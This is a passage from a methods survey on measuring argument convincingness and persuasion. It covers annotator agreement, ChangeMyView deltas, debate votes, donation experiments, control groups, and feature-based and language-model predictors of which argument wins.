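The two methods gave fairly consistent results. In 75 percent of the pairs, the argument with the higher individual score also won the direct comparison, and the figure rose to 84 percent when the scores differed by more than 0.5. The comparisons were also largely transitive. Of the 892 sets of three arguments in which annotators had compared every pair, 96.2 percent contained no loop (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). Random choices would have produced no loop in 75 percent of sets, because only two of the eight possible outcomes form a loop. But Toledo and colleagues used only pairs whose individual scores differed by at least 0.2, and loops are less likely when most pairs have a clear winner.

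Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, applied the yes-or-no question to 30,497 arguments on 71 topics, with ten annotators for each. Instead of counting every vote equally, they weighted each one by the annotator's reliability, defined as that person's average agreement with other annotators who had judged at least 50 of the same arguments:

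score(a) = (summed reliability of annotators who said yes) / (summed reliability of all annotators who voted on a)

Suppose seven annotators would recommend the resident's letter and three would not. A simple average gives 0.70. If the seven have a reliability of 0.10 each and the three have 0.20 each, the score weighted by reliability is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.54.

Gretz and colleagues compared the weighted scores with simple averages by asking new annotators to choose between pairs of arguments that the two methods ranked differently. The annotators agreed with the weighted scores 59 percent of the time, a modest improvement. They agreed with MACE's scores over simple averages slightly more often, at 61 percent. But MACE pushes most scores towards 0 or 1, because it assumes that each argument has a true label. The weighted scores are spread more evenly, so Gretz and colleagues tended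 to prefer them.

Small differences in these scores only weakly predict which argument wins a direct comparison. When two weighted scores were within 0.25 of each other, the higher-scoring argument won only 66 percent of the time. When the scores were more than 0.75 apart, the higher-scoring argument always won, but fewer than 1 percent of pairs were that far apart.

### What low agreement means

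The IBM researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For example, if two annotators each say yes to 70 percent of arguments, they will agree 58 percent of the time even if their answers are unrelated (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). If they agree 62 percent of the time, kappa is 0.04 / 0.42, or about 0.1. The IBM researchers found roughly this kappa when they asked about quality.

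| Question to the annotators | Toledo and colleagues | Gretz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which side is the argument on? | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Would you recommend it for a speech? | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Which of two would most people prefer? | 0.42 | not asked |

The annotators disagreed about which arguments were good, but their high agreement about which side an argument was on shows that they were reading the texts.

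Annotators appear to agree much more when comparing two arguments than when judging one at a time, but the two kinds of judgement were collected under different conditions. Toledo and colleagues chose pairs likely to have a clear winner, and they discarded annotators who agreed too little with others about the pairs. For the single judgements, they screened annotators on whether they could tell which side an argument was on and whether they said yes too often. The questions were also worded differently, and people asked what most others would prefer may agree more than people asked for their own recommendation.

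An argument's average score can be fairly stable even when the individual votes are not. Toledo and colleagues split the votes on 1,154 arguments into two halves, each with at least seven votes per argument, and the scores from the two halves correlated at 0.53. A standard formula for combining two halves, 2r / (1 + r), gives a reliability of about 0.69 for the full set of votes. In the data from Gretz and colleagues, the scores from two sets of five votes correlated at 0.42, which implies a reliability of about 0.59 for all ten. These scores are good enough for studying thousands of arguments together, but they are a weak basis for telling one writer that their argument is worse than someone else's.

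Low agreement can mean that annotators guessed or read carelessly, which is a defect in the data, or that they had different standards, which is not. In the first case, more votes would bring the average closer to the right answer. In the second, more votes would only give a more precise estimate of an average view that few people hold. The split-half test cannot distinguish between these cases, because two random halves of a divided audience are divided in the same way. Asking the same people again after a few months would help, since guesses would change and settled standards should not.

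### Experts and scoring guides

Another way to raise agreement is to ask experts narrower questions instead of the general one. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts each rate 320 arguments on all 15 dimensions of their taxonomy.

The taxonomy has a local and a global version of each of the three requirements for cogency. The local version applies to the argument alone, and the global version to its part in the wider debate. To be globally sufficient, the resident's letter must also answer expected objections, such as the point about ambulances. Global relevance depends on whether the argument helps to settle the dispute, and global acceptability also covers how the argument is expressed.

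Asking narrower questions does not remove the disagreement, because experts' ratings on many of these dimensions depend on what they already believe. Wachsmuth's *Assessment of the Quality of Argumentation* includes an exchange in which one person cites a police study that found no link between the number of refugees and crime, and the other asks why anyone should believe the police. An expert who trusts the police would rate the premise acceptable, while one who does not might rate it worthless.

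The taxonomy can also help check what crowd scores measure. Gretz and colleagues had three experts rate 100 of their arguments on ten of the dimensions, on a scale from 1 to 3, without knowing the crowd's scores. The top and bottom fifths differed most in global relevance (by 0.72) and effectiveness (by 0.64). The researchers left out credibility and emotional appeal, which they thought unlikely to matter in such short texts, so the results cannot show whether either affected the crowd. Wachsmuth and colleagues think the UKPConvArg1 labels really reflect effectiveness, because the judgments are so subjective. They cite Perelman's distinction between persuasive argumentation, which aims at a particular audience, and convincing argumentation, which aims at all reasonable people.

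Teachers need a score for each essay, because telling students that their argument was more convincing than someone else's does not help them improve it. Wachsmuth and colleagues describe earlier work in which annotators scored 1,000 student essays on a seven-step scale by how many readers each essay would persuade. The annotators' scores were within one step of each other in 67 percent of the cases examined, compared with 39 percent for scores picked at random.

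Carlile, Gurrapadi and colleagues (2018), in *Give Me More Feedback*, thought that students learned too little from one score per essay. They took 102 essays that other researchers had divided into main claims, supporting claims and premises, and scored the persuasiveness of each part together with whatever directly supported or attacked it. A score of 6 meant a very clear argument that would persuade most readers. A 3 meant one that might persuade readers who already leaned towards agreeing, and a 1 meant that the writer had not argued for anything. The annotators also rated features that could explain the score, including eloquence, specificity, relevance and the strength of the evidence. Language errors lower the persuasiveness score under their scoring guide, so a fluent writer may get a higher mark than a clumsy one for the same reasoning.

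According to the conference poster for *Give Me More Feedback*, two native English speakers trained on five essays and then both scored 30, while each remaining essay had only one scorer. Agreement on the relevance of premises was among the lowest. This is not very surprising, because the link between a premise and a claim often depends on an unstated assumption that not every reader supplies.

### Keeping the disagreement

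Most of these methods treat disagreement as an error to remove. MACE and the reliability weights both give less influence to annotators who often differ from the rest. Suppose a fifth of annotators are persuaded by personal testimony and the others by statistics. The first group will agree with the rest less often and get a lower reliability, so their votes will count for less than a fifth of the score, even if they read every argument carefully.

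*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) argues that several assessments of the same argument can be valid. On this view, researchers should publish each annotator's verdict and some information about the annotator, as well as the average. A model could then learn to predict how divided readers will be, or what a particular kind of reader will think. For Mill Road, it might predict that 80 percent of parents and 20 percent of shopkeepers would find a letter convincing, which is more useful to the resident than an average of 50 percent.

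UKPConvArg1 already allows a first attempt, because Habernal and Gurevych released the individual workers' information with it and had let workers record their own views on the topics. Two-thirds had no view, 20 percent agreed with the side they were judging and 14 percent disagreed. Researchers could compare the verdicts of the last two groups, but with only five votes per pair they would have to pool many pairs to find a difference. Ten votes per argument would not help much. If five parents split 3 to 2 in favour of a letter and five shopkeepers split 3 to 2 against it, the difference could easily be chance. To keep the disagreement, researchers therefore need either many more votes per argument or far fewer arguments.

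## Recording whether people changed their minds

An annotator can call an argument convincing without changing their own view. To find out whether an argument changed someone's mind, researchers need to know what that person thought before encountering it and what they thought or did afterwards. Some researchers get this information from forums and public debates, where people report their own changes of mind. Others set up conversations or experiments and collect it themselves.

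### ChangeMyView and the delta

People who post on ChangeMyView accept that they may be wrong and invite others to argue with them. Under the forum's rules, they must explain their view in at least 500 characters and respond to challengers promptly. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with a delta (the character Δ) and explains how and why. A program called DeltaBot confirms each delta and keeps a tally for each user.

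For *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected the forum's discussions from its start in January 2013 to August 2015. Each discussion forms a tree, with the original post at the root and the replies branching off it. The researchers used 18,363 trees from before 8 May 2015 to train their models and kept 2,263 later ones for testing. The training trees contain about 1.1 million posts and replies by almost 70,000 people.

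Even on this forum, most posters keep their view. About 70 percent of trees with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the poster ended without a delta. The figure excludes posts that attracted little discussion, so the rate for the whole forum may differ.

A delta belongs to a particular reply, which lets researchers compare a success and a failure under the same post. Tan and colleagues matched each line of argument that won a delta with the failed one in the same discussion whose opening reply used the most similar words. They measured similarity as

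Jaccard similarity = (number of different words in both replies) / (number of different words in either reply)

and left out very common words such as "the". Two replies of 40 different words each that share 20 of them have a similarity of 20/60, or 0.33. The matching produced 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing.

In one pair, the poster thought people should be free to drive at any speed as long as they were not reckless. One challenger asked who would decide what counts as reckless, and how a court would work out who had caused a crash. The other, who won the delta, asked the poster to imagine driving 65 miles an hour on a highway and coming up behind someone doing 40. Comparing such pairs controls for the poster and the topic, and partly for the content, but not for the length or timing of the replies.

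A missing delta shows only that the poster did not announce a change. The poster may never have read the reply, or may have gone from certain to doubtful and not thought that worth a delta. Someone else may have made the same point first and got the credit. Tan and colleagues tried to make sure that the poster had seen some of the failed arguments by using only discussions in which at least three of them began before the poster's last reply. Replies without a delta probably changed fewer minds on average than replies with one, so the label is useful across thousands of replies but is weak evidence about any single one.

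A delta is better evidence, because the poster has to explain the change in public. But posters may award one for a correction to a detail while keeping their main view. They have also asked to be challenged, so an argument that persuades them may not persuade people who didn't ask.

### Votes before and after a debate

On the website debate.org, two users argued over a question in several rounds and other users voted on the result. *Towards Understanding Persuasion in Computational Argumentation* (Durmus, 2021) describes a dataset that Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie built from these debates. Voters stated which debater they agreed with before and after the debate. Durmus separates voters who started out undecided from those who switched sides. The dataset also includes voters' profiles, which list their political and religious ideology and their positions on issues such as abortion, so researchers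 can study the role of prior beliefs.

The weakness of these votes is that people gave both answers after the debate. They had to give the "before" answer from memory, and someone who has just accepted a view may misremember how firmly they opposed it.

Oxford-style debates avoid this problem because the live audience votes before and after the debate. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) collected the transcripts and results of 108 such debates from the American series Intelligence Squared. Two teams of experts argue for and against a motion, and listeners vote for, against or undecided. The team whose share of the vote grows more wins. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the side in favour gained 20 percentage points and the side against gained 5. Both sides could gain because undecided listeners made up their minds.

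This way of scoring prevents a team from winning just because the audience agreed with it from the start. It puts a popular team at a disadvantage, since a side that begins with 80 percent of the vote cannot gain more than 20 percentage points. The totals can also hide changes of mind. If 15 listeners in 100 switch from one side to the other and 15 others switch the other way, the totals stay the same even though 30 people have changed their minds.

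The main limitation is that each debate has only one result for an average of about 12,800 words from the debaters, so the votes cannot show which argument decided it. *Winning on the Merits* (2017), which uses the same debate series, adds that the speakers and audiences in the series are more educated than those of most public debates, and that predictions may be less accurate elsewhere.

### Conversations that end in a donation

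*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) measured persuasion by donations, because it is easier to say you have changed your mind than to give money away. The study paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned one to be the persuader and the other the persuadee. The persuader received tips on persuasion and tried to get the persuadee to donate part of their pay for the task to Save the Children. The persuadee knew only that they would be talking about a charity. After at least ten turns each, both privately entered the amount they wanted to give, so a persuadee who had said yes out of politeness could still enter nothing. The persuadee donated in 545 of the 1,017 conversations, or 54 percent.

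Wang and colleagues then labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 of the conversations according to ten strategies. Seven were appeals, such as giving reasons, stirring emotions or promising to make a donation of one's own. The other three were types of question, such as asking whether the other person had heard of the charity.

The strategies only weakly predicted who would donate. According to *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), Wang and colleagues tested the ten strategies on 252 conversations and found that only one, giving practical information about how to donate, was significantly associated with donating. They did not correct for the number of tests. If no strategy was associated with donating, ten independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce at least one significant result about 40 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The 2026 paper used language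 models to label all 1,017 conversations and also found that strategies predicted donations only weakly. Trying to make the persuadee feel guilty seemed to make a donation less likely.

Even a strong association would not have shown that a strategy works, because persuaders choose what to say next based on the answers they get. Practical information tended to come late in the conversation, when some persuadees had presumably already agreed and wanted to know how to pay. Assigning the roles at random does not solve this problem, because persuaders still choose their own strategies. Since every persuadee talked to a persuader, there is also no way to tell how many of the 54 percent would have donated anyway.

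### Ratings before and after reading

In 2024 the AI company Anthropic released a dataset that records how readers' opinions changed after a single argument of about 250 words. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read an argument for it written by either a person or a language model, and rated the claim again. An argument's score is the second rating minus the first, averaged over three readers. The 56 claims were about issues on which few people have firm views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration.

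With only three readers per argument, one person who moves by three points raises an argument's score by a whole point. This makes the scores more useful for comparing large groups of arguments, which is how Anthropic used them, than for comparing individual arguments.

Anthropic also checked whether ratings would change for reasons other than the arguments. It gave some participants arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings barely moved. This suggests that careless clicking did not cause the changes on other claims. But people are already sure about the freezing point of water, while someone unsure about space exploration might give a different rating the second time just because they had thought about it for a few minutes. Measuring that effect requires a group who rate the same claim twice without reading the argument.

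### What a control group adds

Suppose researchers ask 400 residents to rate, from 0 to 100, their support for a lower speed limit on Mill Road. They randomly assign 200 to read the resident's letter (the treated group) and the other 200 to read nothing (the control group). A week later they ask everyone again.

| Group | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 50 | 61 | +11 |
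| Control | 50 | 53 | +3 |

The letter's persuasive effect is 61 − 53 = 8 points. Support in the control group rose by 3 points without the letter, perhaps because the local paper reported a crash that week. Since the letter was assigned at random, support in the treated group would probably have risen by about 3 points without it too. Without a control group, researchers would have attributed the treated group's full 11-point rise to the letter.

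The effect is an average, because nobody can observe what a particular reader would have thought without the letter. An effect of 8 points could mean that every reader moved by 8, or that one reader in ten moved by 80 and the rest didn't move.

The difference between the two final means is also only an estimate. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30, its standard error is √(30²/200 + 30²/200) = 3, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14. To narrow the interval to 2 points either side of the estimate, the researchers would need about 1,700 people in each group. They can also narrow it somewhat by adjusting for each person's rating before the letter.

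### What can still go wrong

Besides reading an argument, the treated residents spent a few minutes thinking about Mill Road, which might have changed their ratings whatever the letter said. An active control deals with this by giving the control group something to read as well, such as a text on another subject or the standard message that the new one would replace. The choice of control can change the result. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a series of experiments from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, four messages each made people more willing to follow health guidelines than no message did, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message. It seems that any reminder helped and the persuasive approach added little.

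A ceiling effect occurs when people start so close to the top of the scale that they have no room to move up. Suppose 40 percent of residents already rate the lower limit at 100, and the letter moves everyone else up by 10 points. The average effect is then 6 points. In a town where only 10 percent start at 100, the same letter would have an average effect of 9 points, and researchers might wrongly conclude that people there were more open to argument.

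Some participants give the answer they think the researchers want. Anthropic notes that this may have affected its own ratings, since people may have reported larger changes to seem persuadable. A control group that reads nothing does not solve this, because only the residents who read the letter can guess its purpose. Researchers can hide the letter among several others, ask for the final rating in what looks like an unrelated survey, or measure something that costs the participant money. People may also have the opposite bias and stay close to their first rating. Most of Anthropic's participants moved by one point or not at all.

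Attrition, the loss of participants before the final question, can produce an effect where there is none. Suppose the letter changes nobody's mind, so that the whole treated group would have ended at 53, like the control group. But it annoys 40 opponents of the lower limit, whose final ratings would have averaged 20, and they drop out. The mean for the 160 who remain is

(200 × 53 − 40 × 20) / 160 ≈ 61

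which looks exactly like an effect of 8 points. The researchers could spot the problem by checking the first ratings of the people who stayed, which would average well above 50.

### Does convincingness predict persuasion?

Health campaigns often show several draft messages to a small group of people and use the one the group rates as most persuasive. In 2018 O'Keefe tested this practice on 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was also more effective in 58 percent of pairs, which was not significantly better than guessing. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' rankings by rating and by effect was −0.05, or practically zero.

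This does not contradict the correlation of 0.41 in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which is across people, not messages. Ratings may also still be of some use, since the 95 percent confidence interval for O'Keefe's result would run from about 50 to 66 percent if the 151 pairs were independent. The measured effects also contain errors, so even perfect ratings would not always pick the message that came out ahead. But they probably explain only part of the poor result. In a study with 161 participants, the median sample size that O'Keefe and Hoeken found, a message that is truly better by r = 0.10 will come out ahead about 90 percent of the time, and one that is better by only 0.05 will do so about 74 percent of the time.

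Several researchers defended the ratings. In replies published the same year, Joseph Cappella argued that they are a reliable and valid measure of persuasiveness, and Kevin Davis and Jennifer Duke pointed to the success of real health campaigns. Later, *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024) reported a three-week trial in which 1,514 American adolescents watched either advertisements against vaping or control videos. The advertisements got higher ratings at the first visit, and by the last visit the adolescents who saw them were less susceptible to vaping. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which itself relies on ratings, cites this trial as evidence against the critics.

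The trial compared advertisements with control videos, but a campaign usually has to choose between two advertisements on the same subject, which is a much finer distinction, so the trial does not settle the matter. It does suggest that the wording of the question matters, because ratings of an advertisement's likely effect on behaviour accounted for its effect on susceptibility much better than ratings of how well it held attention and got people thinking. Annotators who choose the more convincing of two arguments are also not reporting a likely effect on their own behaviour.

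The best evidence for ratings is still Blumenau and Lauderdale's second experiment, but it compared the strongest arguments with the weakest, while O'Keefe's pairs were mostly different versions of the same message. Ratings may therefore be able to distinguish a very strong argument from a very weak one, but not to choose between two competent drafts.

Asking people to predict the effect on others does not seem to work any better. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers measured the effects of 172 real campaign messages on 23,167 people, then asked 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance, and professionals with more experience did no better than those with less.

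Attitudes are a much better guide to behaviour, at least for choosing between messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results within 317 studies and found that one message's advantage over another was much the same whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A campaign can therefore learn a good deal by asking people what they think of the policy rather than the message.

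The drawback is that these experiments need many participants. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people, or roughly 800 people per advertisement. At that rate, testing both arguments in each of Tan and colleagues' 3,456 training pairs would take about 5.5 million participants. Researchers who want to train a model on thousands of arguments have therefore mostly relied on deltas and ratings, despite their faults.

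## Predicting persuasion from the wording of an argument

Researchers can train a statistical model on thousands of labelled arguments to find wording that the successful ones share. Tan and colleagues trained theirs on their matched pairs of ChangeMyView replies, in which only one reply had won a delta. The model had to pick the winner of each pair, so guessing would be right half the time. The timing of the replies also predicted success, but they left it out to measure how well the text alone predicted it.

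### Overlap with the original post

Some of the features Tan and colleagues measured depend on both the reply and the post it answers. Let A be the set of different words in the reply and O the set of different words in the original post. One of their measures of overlap is

reply fraction = |A ∩ O| / |A|

where |A ∩ O| is the number of words in both texts and |A| the number in the reply. Another is the Jaccard similarity with which they had formed the pairs, |A ∩ O| / |A ∪ O|, now applied to a reply and the post.

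Suppose the shopkeeper on Mill Road posts, "A lower speed limit would hurt my shop." Removing very common words such as "would" leaves five content words (lower, speed, limit, hurt, shop). One resident answers, "Where towns cut the speed limit, pedestrians stayed longer and spent more." Another answers, "A lower limit will not hurt business, because drivers adapt."

| | First reply | Second reply |
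|---|---|---|
| Content words in the reply | 8 | 6 |
| Content words shared with the post | 2 | 3 |
| Reply fraction | 2/8 = 0.25 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Content words in at least one text | 5 + 8 − 2 = 11 | 5 + 6 − 3 = 8 |
| Jaccard similarity | 2/11 ≈ 0.18 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

Like the first resident's reply, the replies that won deltas tended to share fewer content words with the post than the failed replies did, on both measures. This was the best single predictor in the study, plausibly because posters have already considered the points they mention, so they learn little from a reply that mostly repeats their words to disagree with them. The first resident introduces pedestrians and their spending, which the shopkeeper may not have thought about.

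However, a reply on an unrelated topic would share no content words with the post, and it would not win a delta. Low overlap could predict success here partly because Tan and colleagues had already chosen pairs of replies that resembled each other, which left few irrelevant ones. The measures also treat "shop" and "business" as different words, despite their similar meanings. Tan and colleagues tried other measures that account for similar meanings, which predicted success on their own but did not improve on the simple word counts.

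### Links, calm words and length

Other features depend only on the reply. Winning replies contained more links, both in total and per word. They also used calmer words, according to published ratings in which "librarian" is calm and "terrorism" is arousing. Whether the words were concrete or abstract made no significant difference. Tan and colleagues corrected for the number of features they tested, so these results are less likely to be flukes than the finding that one strategy was significant in the charity conversations.

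Winning replies also contained more examples, paragraphs and hedges (such as "it could be the case"). But they were longer, and longer replies contain more of almost everything. Choosing the longer reply picked the winner about 60 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 66 percent when Tan and colleagues compared the total number of words each challenger wrote in the same line of argument.

To find out which features predicted success independently of length, they cut the longer reply in each pair to the word count of the shorter one. Winning replies still had more links, used calmer words and overlapped less with the post in content words. Some other results reversed. Before the cut, for example, winning replies shared a larger proportion of very common words with the post than losing replies did, but afterwards they shared a smaller proportion.

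If a feature still predicts success after replies are truncated, it is more than a stand-in for length. If it stops predicting success, it may have been only a stand-in, or truncation may have removed the relevant text, since the best evidence may come at the end of an argument.

Tan and colleagues then tested their models on the 807 test pairs, where guessing between the two replies would be right half the time. The overlap features alone picked the winner 65.1 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 62 to 68. A bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order, was right 59.6 percent of the time. The overlap features did almost as well on the shortened replies, and adding all the other features hardly helped.

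### Neural networks

A bag-of-words model ignores word order, so it represents "cars endanger children" and "children endanger cars" identically. Neural networks can take word order into account and learn their own features from the text. Habernal and Gurevych (2016) used a bidirectional LSTM to predict which of two debate arguments annotators would find more convincing. This type of network processes a text in both directions and carries information from word to word. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (Hoang, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) describes a later network by Dutta, Das and Chakraborty, which classified ChangeMyView conversations by analysing their claims and premises. Researchers have since moved to large pre-trained models such as RoBERTa, which they train further on labelled arguments.

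These networks give predictions without an explanation in terms that a writer or psychologist could use, and their results can be unstable when there is little training data. Gong and colleagues trained RoBERTa ten times on the same debate pairs, changing only the random starting point, and its accuracy ranged from 52 to 85 percent. They did not tune its settings, so a more careful setup might well give steadier results.

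### The Persuasion Index

With the Persuasion Index, Gong and colleagues try to return to features that people can inspect. The index describes a text by 15 dimensions drawn from theories of persuasion.

| Heading | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Logos | Evidence, specificity, logic and cohesion, argumentation, opponent's view |
| Ethos | Authority and credibility, politeness, commitment, style |
| Pathos | Sentiment, impact, engagement, reciprocity, scarcity and urgency, propaganda |

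The dimensions are made up of 55 narrower features, which a program detects mainly with word lists and simple rules. The evidence dimension, for example, has three features, which cover numbers, references to sources, and names of people, organisations and places. For many features, Gong and colleagues wrote a short list of words based on theory, asked the language model GPT-5.4-mini to suggest more, and had people remove the bad suggestions.

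Most features get a score between 0 and 1 from the formula

score = 1 − e^(−0.5r)

where r is the number of matches per 100 tokens (roughly, words). A letter of 150 words that uses causal words such as "because" three times has r = 2 and scores 0.63. Using them six times would raise the score to 0.86, and twelve times to 0.98, so the first few matches count most. For rarer signals the program records only whether they occur. The score for a dimension is the average of its features.

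The index measures how a text presents itself, not whether it is true or logical, so an invented statistic scores as highly as a real one. The same word can also lower one score and raise another. "Might" lowers a text's score for authority, because hedging sounds less powerful, but raises its score for politeness. To test the index, Gong and colleagues showed people pairs of texts, one scoring high on a dimension and one scoring low, and asked which had more of that quality. People agreed with the index in 86 percent of 289 comparisons.

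To predict which of two arguments is more convincing, Gong and colleagues used logistic regression:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + w · (x_a − x_b))))

Here x_a and x_b are the lists of feature scores for the two arguments, w is a list of weights learned from the training data, and c is a constant. Apart from the constant, this is the Bradley-Terry model, with each argument's score calculated from its wording instead of from its wins and losses. The model can therefore score an argument that nobody has compared with another.

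### Predicting ratings and predicting changes of mind

Gong and colleagues tested the index on four datasets and compared it with RoBERTa and with GPT-4o, a language model that they simply asked for a verdict. The task was to choose between two arguments in UKPConvArg1 and the IBM data, and to judge one text at a time in the other two datasets.

| Dataset | What counts as success | Index, 55 features | GPT-4o | RoBERTa, mean of ten runs |
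|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg1 | Annotators find it more convincing | 0.775 | 0.855 | 0.697 |
| IBM | Annotators judge it better | 0.590 | 0.650 | 0.543 |
| ChangeMyView | The poster awards a delta | 0.585 | 0.528 | 0.510 |
| Anthropic | The reader's rating rises by more than one point | 0.533 | 0.328 | 0.540 |

Only about a third of the readers in the Anthropic data moved that far, so a program that always answered "not persuasive" would be right about 67 percent of the time, more often than any of the three models. GPT-4o labelled almost every argument persuasive, which explains its very low accuracy. Gong and colleagues trained the index to give successes and failures equal weight rather than to maximise accuracy. Even so, it correctly identified only 54 percent of the successes and about 53 percent of the failures, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 777 test cases.

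The table only partly supports the conclusion that wording predicts ratings well and changes of mind badly. Accuracy was high on the UKPConvArg1 ratings, but the IBM results are also based on ratings, and the index did no better on them than on deltas. The high accuracy on UKPConvArg1 is probably due in large part to the losing arguments, many of which were off-topic or nonsense. Two competent arguments are harder to tell apart, whether the label records a rating or a change of mind.

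The ChangeMyView result is also not directly comparable with the 65.1 percent that Tan and colleagues achieved. They compared two replies to the same post, while the index scored each reply alone, without the post, so it could not use the overlap between reply and post.

### Weights that change with the setting

The regression weights show which dimensions go with success. Gong and colleagues put all the dimensions on a common scale. On UKPConvArg1, evidence has a weight of 0.49. If two arguments score the same on every other dimension, a lead of one standard deviation in evidence multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.49, or about 1.6.

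| Dimension | UKPConvArg1 | IBM | ChangeMyView | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.03* |
| Logic and cohesion | 0.49 | 0.05* | 0.02* | 0.00* |
| Sentiment | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.03* | −0.03* |
| Authority and credibility | 0.09* | 0.02* | −0.01* | 0.12* |
| Engagement | −0.14 | −0.27 | −0.02* | −0.06* |

(An asterisk marks a weight that is not significantly different from zero at the 5 percent level.)

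Evidence is the most consistent of these, with a clear positive weight in three of the four datasets. Connecting words such as "because" and "therefore" mattered a great deal to the annotators of UKPConvArg1 but apparently had no effect in the other three datasets. Engagement, which includes questions and words such as "you" and "we", has a negative weight in all four datasets, but the weight is clearly below zero in only two. Gong and colleagues warn that counting pronouns is a poor way to measure whether a story absorbed its audience.

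The weights also vary by topic. In the debate about banning plastic water bottles, evidence had a weight of 1.48. In the debate about whether a bad father is better than none, logic and cohesion had the highest weight (1.00). Emotional language did best in a debate about who founded Singapore, where talk of consequences had a negative weight (−0.60). A model for a single topic has far fewer pairs to learn from, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

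In the IBM data, arguments for a proposal did better with explicit claims and appeals to authority, while arguments against it did better with evidence and a tone of compromise. Advice such as "cite more evidence" may therefore be sound on average but fail for a particular topic or side.

A model can give a dimension a large weight without depending on it. Gong and colleagues removed one group of features at a time from the full model and refitted it on UKPConvArg1. They measured the drop in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Removing all three evidence features lowered AUC by only 0.0002, from 0.858, presumably because other features carry much the same information. Removing argument length lowered it by 0.028, the largest drop for any single feature, so length was still one of the most useful predictors ten years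 after Tan and colleagues' study.

### When test arguments also appear in training

Gong and colleagues randomly assigned 80 percent of the items in each dataset to training and the rest to testing. When the items are pairs of arguments, the same argument can appear in both sets. The 11,650 pairs in UKPConvArg1 contain only 1,052 different arguments, so each argument appears in many pairs. The regression used 1,600 training pairs, enough for each argument to appear about three times. If Gong and colleagues drew the pairs at random, roughly 95 percent of the arguments in the test pairs had also appeared in training.

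Suppose a well-reasoned argument for school uniforms wins nearly all its comparisons and happens to contain several exclamation marks. Training will raise the weight the model gives to exclamation marks, which will help it with test pairs that include the same argument, but not with a new debate about parking. This advantage may be modest for a regression with 55 weights, which cannot memorise a thousand texts, but a large neural network has more room to memorise.

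The topics overlap as well, because a random split puts pairs from the same 16 debates in both the training and test sets. GPT-4o was not fitted to these pairs, although its general training data may have included the public dataset. On a new topic, the index could therefore trail GPT-4o by more than the 8 points in the table. Leaving whole topics out of training and testing on those would show whether it does. Tan and colleagues' test was stricter, since it used posts and replies from later months.

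The Anthropic data have a similar problem. Several people read each argument, so splitting the data by reader can put the same argument in both the training and test sets. Even with this possible advantage, the index did barely better than chance.

### Asking language models to rate features first

Word lists miss irony, implied claims and most of what makes an example apt. Two groups of researchers have used language models to rate such qualities, then trained a simpler program to predict persuasiveness from the ratings.

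Hoang and colleagues had three language models rate Tan and colleagues' replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including how interesting, shareable, positive and truthful they seemed. The qualities came from an earlier experiment with human readers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then used the ratings to predict whether each reply had won a delta. With ratings from Gemma 2, one of the three models, the forest was right 82 percent of the time. When Hoang and colleagues asked Gemma 2 directly which reply was more persuasive, it was right 57 percent of the time. Ratings of how interesting a reply would be if it were true were among the best predictors, and ratings of truthfulness were among the worst.

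An accuracy of 82 percent would be a large advance on these replies, but there are two reasons for caution. The language models rated both replies to a post in a single prompt, and the paper does not mention shuffling their order. If the winner always came first and Gemma 2 rated first replies differently because of their position, the ratings would reveal which reply had won. The prompt also listed one of the eight qualities as "persuasive", so that rating was closer to a prediction of the outcome than to a feature of the text.

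In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) found that language models shown two replies together tended to choose the second, whatever it contained. They therefore showed the models one reply at a time.

Labruna and colleagues use a language model to score a reply on six strategies: attacking someone's reputation, distracting from the topic, manipulative wording, oversimplifying, justifying a statement, and calling for action. For each strategy, the model first writes an analysis of how the reply uses it, then gives a score from 1 to 10. The simplest way to choose a winner is to average the six scores, but this assumes that every strategy is equally useful. They therefore also trained a small neural network on the scores, which could learn, for example, that justification helps and distraction does not.

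They tested five language models on the same 807 pairs that Tan and colleagues had used.

| Method | Accuracy across the five models |
|---|---|
| Score the reply alone | 54–57% |
| Score the reply after reading the original post | 59–62% |
| Average the six strategy scores | 61–63% |
| Neural network trained on the strategy scores | 61–65% |

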